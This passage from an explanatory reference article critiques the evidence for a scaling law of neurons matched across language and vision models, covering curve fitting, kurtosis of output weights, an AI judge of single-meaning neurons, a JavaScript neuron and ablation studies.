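The five language curves share much of their data, so their similar exponents are weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Their 21 points come from only 14 direct comparisons between two models, because the three-family curves reuse matches from the two-family ones. OPT models appear on four of the five curves. If OPT-13B had unusually many matchable neurons, it would raise a point on three curves. The vision curves similarly draw on the same five image generators.

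A researcher could fit one common exponent to the 14 direct comparisons, with a separate constant c for each pair of families, and then repeat the fit leaving out one model at a time. The common fit would estimate the exponent more precisely than any single curve, and the repeated fits would show whether one model is responsible for the trend.

The exponent also depends on whether model size is measured in neurons or parameters. The language models grow about 300-fold in parameters but only 50-fold in neurons, so an exponent of 0.6 against neurons is about 0.4 against parameters. If the matched share of neurons were constant, the exponent would be 1 against neurons but about 0.69 against parameters, which could easily be mistaken for a shrinking share. Dravid and colleagues use neuron count, which is the right axis for a claim about share, but their exponents aren't directly comparable with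 those of scaling laws plotted against parameters.

The exponent also depends on the choice to average the two models' neuron counts. Pythia-1.4B and GPT2-1.5B have similar numbers of parameters, but Pythia has 196,608 neurons (24 layers of 8,192) and GPT-2 has 307,200 (48 layers of 6,400). In the smaller pairs on that curve, the two models have equal neuron counts. If the curve had an exponent of 0.60 against the average count, it would have 0.68 against the smaller model's count and 0.54 against the larger's. For this three-point curve, the exponents produced by changing only the choice of count span most of the reported range.

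The same example changes width and depth together, as is usual along a scaling curve. Doubling the number of layers might add matches at a different rate from doubling the neurons in each layer. Researchers would need to vary width and depth separately to distinguish these effects.

### Better fits

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that scaling-law studies often report one best-fitting curve without estimating its uncertainty. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, does estimate it. The study averages repeated runs at each size before fitting, then draws 1,000 plausible sets of parameters around the best fit and uses their spread as a 95% interval.

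Some ways of calculating an interval don't work with only three points. The bootstrap, a common method, resamples the points at random and refits the line each time. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a bootstrap from three points "essentially degenerate", because so few points almost completely determine the line. It instead reports how much the exponent changes with the range of data fitted. For matched neurons, that would mean refitting once without the smallest pair of models and once without the largest, and reporting both exponents.

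The alternative curves should include one with an added constant, count = c₀ + c·N^α. In the six-point example, adding the constant changes the exponent from 0.71 to 1. But the constant is hard to estimate. In the study of atomic forces, the equivalent constant could drop almost to zero when the researchers weighted the points differently, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the constant can distort the exponent. The constant also makes the curve harder to fit. A straight line on logarithmic axes has a single best fit, but according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the usual search methods for more complicated scaling laws may miss the best solution.

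*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends looking at the residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted line. In the three-point example, the outer counts are 10 to 15% above the line and the middle one is 21% below it, which suggests that the curve bends upwards. Real counts vary between training runs, so a single bend like this could be chance. Dravid and colleagues used only one trained version of each model for the main curves. If another training run of the largest model gave 20% more matches, the exponent would rise by about 0.04 on the six-point curve and 0.09 on the Pythia–GPT-2 curve. Several training runs at each size would show whether differences that large are common.

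Held-out sizes are a stricter test, because the curve has to predict a count that was not used in the fit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes held-out points in every plot. In the six-point example, a power law fitted to the five smaller sizes predicts about 14,000 matches at the largest size, while the true count is almost 16,800.

Two existing models, OPT-66B and Qwen2.5-72B, would be a suitable pair to add to the OPT–Qwen2.5 curve. Each has about 2.4 million neurons, 50% more than the average for the largest pair now on the curve. A power law with an exponent of 0.6 predicts that the new pair would have 28% more matches than the current largest pair, whereas a fixed core of 1,200 neurons plus a constant 2% share predicts 48% more. Matching the new pair would take somewhat over 400 GPU-hours if compute grows with the number of correlations.

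## Evidence from outside the match count

Researchers can also compare matched and unmatched neurons on properties that the matching rule never used. If the matches were accidental, matched neurons would be close to a random sample and should look like the rest. If accidental pairs caused the growth in matches, the gap between the two groups should shrink as models get larger. Suppose neurons in true pairs average 10 on some measure and all others average 0. If 20% of the pairs are accidental in small models and 60% in large ones, the average for matched neurons falls from 8 to 4. A gap that widens with model size is evidence against this explanation, as long as the measure works the same way at every size.

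Dravid and colleagues report a widening gap between matched neurons and the rest, which they call the Neuron Polarization Effect. Their theory predicts that, with an exponent of 0.6 for the match count, the average isolation score of matched neurons grows as N^0.4, or almost fivefold over a fiftyfold range of sizes, while the average for the rest shrinks towards zero. Isolation scores can't be observed in real models, so the researchers used substitutes.

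### Output weights

A neuron's output weights are the vector it adds to the model's internal state when it fires. A language model has an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, which it uses to score that token as the next one. Dravid and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and every unembedding vector, then calculated the excess kurtosis of those values. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and high when a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron that raises the scores of only a few related tokens has high excess kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that does this for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

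In Pythia, the average kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size, while that of unmatched neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) supports the use of kurtosis, reporting that neurons with a single coherent concept have high kurtosis over the vocabulary.

This is the best of the outside evidence because matching uses only activations, and two neurons can fire alike whatever their output weights are. Depth could still distort the comparison, since Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with a focused effect on the vocabulary become more common after about the middle of the network. But Dravid and colleagues found no consistent change in the depth of matches as models grow, so depth probably doesn't explain the trend. Gurnee and colleagues also ranked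 each neuron against others in its own layer in three small models, and the recurring neurons still stood out.

Model width is a more serious problem, by this reference's own calculation. Suppose that a neuron's output weights have a cosine similarity of c with one token's unembedding vector, and that the other tokens' vectors point in random directions. For moderate values of c, the excess kurtosis is roughly

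c⁴ · d² / V

where d is the length of the vectors and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, and d grows from 768 in the 160M model to 5,120 in the 12B model. With c fixed at 0.3, the kurtosis rises from about 0.1 to about 4. The neuron is no better aligned with its token, but random directions are closer to perpendicular in a wider space, so the one large value stands out more. A neuron with no preferred token stays near zero at any width.

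The reported pattern could therefore appear even if no neuron became purer. The neuron in the wider model is more selective in one sense, because it disturbs other tokens less, but that doesn't show how many features make it fire. The effect is probably weaker in real models, because their unembedding vectors don't point in random directions. Researchers could check this by plotting the largest cosines directly at each model size. Until then, the gap between matched and unmatched neurons at a given size is better established than the growth of that gap with size.

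A kurtosis near zero is also weak evidence that unmatched neurons mix unrelated features. Many neurons act on later layers and have little direct effect on the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found some that appear to switch attention heads off, a clear job that this measure wasn't designed to detect. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, which he calls preliminary, left only about 2 to 4% of neuron poles unexplained, according to IBTimes UK. If that figure is roughly right, most unmatched neurons in that model must be readable.

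### Judgements of single meaning

Image models have no vocabulary, so Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as a judge. For each neuron, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images with the highest average activation, out of 50,000, along with maps of where the neuron fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. At each model size, they tested five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched ones.

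In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of neurons judged to have a single meaning rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. The judge accepted fewer neurons as the number of images it saw increased from 2 to 50, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same.

In a validation test, the judge received the top 20 images for each randomly chosen neuron in the smallest OpenCLIP model, then sorted ten new images. Five were the neuron's next most activating images and five came from the bottom half. The judge's accuracy was 0.79, against 0.50 for guessing. It found about 70% of the activating images, and about 86% of its picks were correct.

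This shows that the judge can learn what activates a neuron, but not that it can tell whether the neuron has a single meaning. If a neuron responds to both dogs and bridges, a judge that detects both will predict its responses well, whether or not it classifies them as one feature. The top and bottom images are also easy to tell apart, and the researchers validated the judge at only one model size. Human labels for a sample of neurons at every size would be a better test.

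It is hard to tell whether a neuron has one meaning or several. Hindustan Times describes an image neuron that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata now interprets as a detector of pointed shapes. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, compared with his recent estimate of about 70%. One judge's percentages therefore mean little on their own. The gap between matched and unmatched neurons is more informative, because the same judge applied the same instructions to both.

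### Whether matching favours certain firing patterns

The recurring neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are usually off and occasionally fire very strongly, so their values before the nonlinearity are highly skewed. One would expect this of a neuron with a single meaning. But correlation may also favour such neurons, because it gives most weight to the largest activations.

This could mislead the judge. Suppose that two neurons in different models have an activation of 10 on the same 1% of inputs. Each also has an activation of 3 on another 4% of inputs, which is independent of the other neuron's 4%. Their correlation is about 0.74, so they would probably match, although each fires four times as often for its private feature as for the shared one. The top 20 images would show only the shared feature, so each neuron would appear to the judge to have a single meaning. Correlation and the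 judge both depend on the strongest activations, so they are less independent than they seem.

Selection could also produce part of the trend. The matched share falls as models grow, so if matching favours selective neurons, it takes a smaller and more extreme group from larger models. Suppose, as an extreme case, that matching always picks the most selective neurons, and that selectivity follows the same exponential distribution, with an average of 1, at every size. If the matched share falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, the average selectivity of matched neurons rises from 4.7 to 6.3, although the population as a whole hasn't changed. (The example and the calculation are this reference's own.)

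In this example the average for unmatched neurons also rises, from 0.91 to 0.97, because more of the selective neurons go unmatched. But Dravid and colleagues found a decline among unmatched neurons on both of their measures. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain their results, though it may account for some of the rise among matched neurons.

A suitable control would pair each matched neuron with an unmatched one from the same layer that has a similar firing rate and skew, then compare the output weights of the two groups at every model size. If the matched neurons still had higher kurtosis, a match would provide information that the firing pattern doesn't. If the gap disappeared, matched neurons could still be selective, but researchers could find equally selective ones from the firing patterns of a single model. Dravid and colleagues compared matched neurons with either a random sample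 of unmatched neurons or all of them, so their results don't separate these possibilities.

### The shift towards code and mathematics

The theory also predicts that larger models share neurons for rarer features. To test this, Dravid and colleagues took the 20 text passages that most strongly activated each matched neuron in Pythia and sorted them into five categories by source. They divided each category's share of these passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, so a ratio of 2 would mean that 24% of the top passages were code.

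Among matched neurons, code and mathematics became more prominent as the Pythia models grew, while general prose and conversation declined. Greater exposure to code can't explain the shift, because all the Pythia models trained on the same data. The researchers repeated the analysis on three random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons at each size and found no comparable change. In Qwen2.5, the results for both matched and unmatched neurons were similar to those in Pythia.

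The unmatched control makes this good evidence that matched neurons change with scale in a way that other neurons don't. But the comparison doesn't control for firing rate. If matching picks rarer firing patterns in larger models, it will tend to pick neurons for less common kinds of text, such as code and mathematics.

The mathematics category is also narrow. It excludes mathematics research papers, which count as scientific text, and contains only DM Mathematics, a set of exercises that a computer program generated from templates. Some of the shift could therefore come from neurons that respond to the exercises' stock phrases.

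### A neuron for JavaScript

Dravid and colleagues also tested one matched neuron in detail. They used a language model to label the neurons in Pythia-6.9B from the passages in the Pile that activated each neuron most. Among the matched neurons labelled as responding to JavaScript, they chose the one with the highest normalised activation on those passages. They then used the same rule to choose an unmatched neuron from the same layer.

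The test used CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6% of its tokens. The researchers ranked the functions by a neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones, up to 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected. They also trained GPT2-1.5B further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

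| Training data | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript functions (the oracle) | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The neuron had a high F1 of 0.98 on CodeSearchNet. The researchers chose it before running it on that dataset, so they couldn't have picked it for its score there. It is hard to explain this neuron as a random mixture of features that happened to match another neuron.

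Perplexity is a less sensitive measure. Selecting data with the unmatched neuron recovered hardly more JavaScript than random selection, yet training on the selected data gave about 60% of the oracle's improvement over random data. Many of the selections were PHP and other web code, which probably helps a model predict JavaScript.

The comparison is also uneven. The matched neuron was the best candidate from the whole network, while the unmatched neuron had to come from the same layer as the matched one. Other layers may contain unmatched neurons that detect JavaScript well.

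One carefully chosen neuron is evidence that real matches exist, but it can't show that their number grows as a power law. CodeSearchNet has labels for all six languages, so researchers could use it for a broader test. At each model size, they could test every matched neuron on it, along with unmatched controls, and count how many identify a language accurately.

### Removing recurring neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tested whether recurring neurons matter to a model's predictions. Setting these neurons' activations to zero changed the model's predicted probabilities and error far more than doing the same to non-recurring neurons. The result held at three points in training and at all three cut-offs for what counts as recurring.

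The size of the comparison group is unclear. The paper describes removing all the non-recurring neurons, about 95% of the total, with minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean GPT2-small works almost normally with a twentieth of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that only a sample of them was removed, in which case the result depends on the sample's size.

Recurring neurons also tend to have large weights, so removing one should change the model's output more than removing a typical neuron would. Most of the damage came from the first layer, and a few unusual neurons could be responsible for much of it. For example, many neurons respond to the marker at the beginning of a sequence, which attention heads often rely on when they have nothing else to attend to. A fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of neurons from each layer, with similar weights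 and firing rates, and exclude those that respond to the marker.

The study also found that over 80% of recurring neurons still passed the test at the next point in training, and over 90% did in the last two layers. If passing were random, only about 6% would pass again, so the label isn't mostly noise. But persistence is weaker outside evidence than ablation, because it uses the same correlations as the original test. The networks and text were also the same, so a match that came from a shared space could persist just as well.

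All these results come from GPT2-small. They help show that recurring neurons are real and probably important, but testing the scaling law would require repeating the ablation at several model sizes.

### What DINOv3 could add

Dravid and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 shows no clear scaling law because of a training constraint, but this is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by training two sets of models that differ only in whether they have the constraint, then matching both with the same image generators.

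DINOv3 could also help distinguish a selection effect from a real rise in selectivity. Dravid and colleagues report the judge's verdicts for DINOv2 but not for DINOv3. If selection causes the rise, selectivity should depend mainly on the matched share and be highest in the DINOv3 models with the smallest share, whatever their size. If larger models develop cleaner neurons, selectivity should rise with size even where the match count doesn't.
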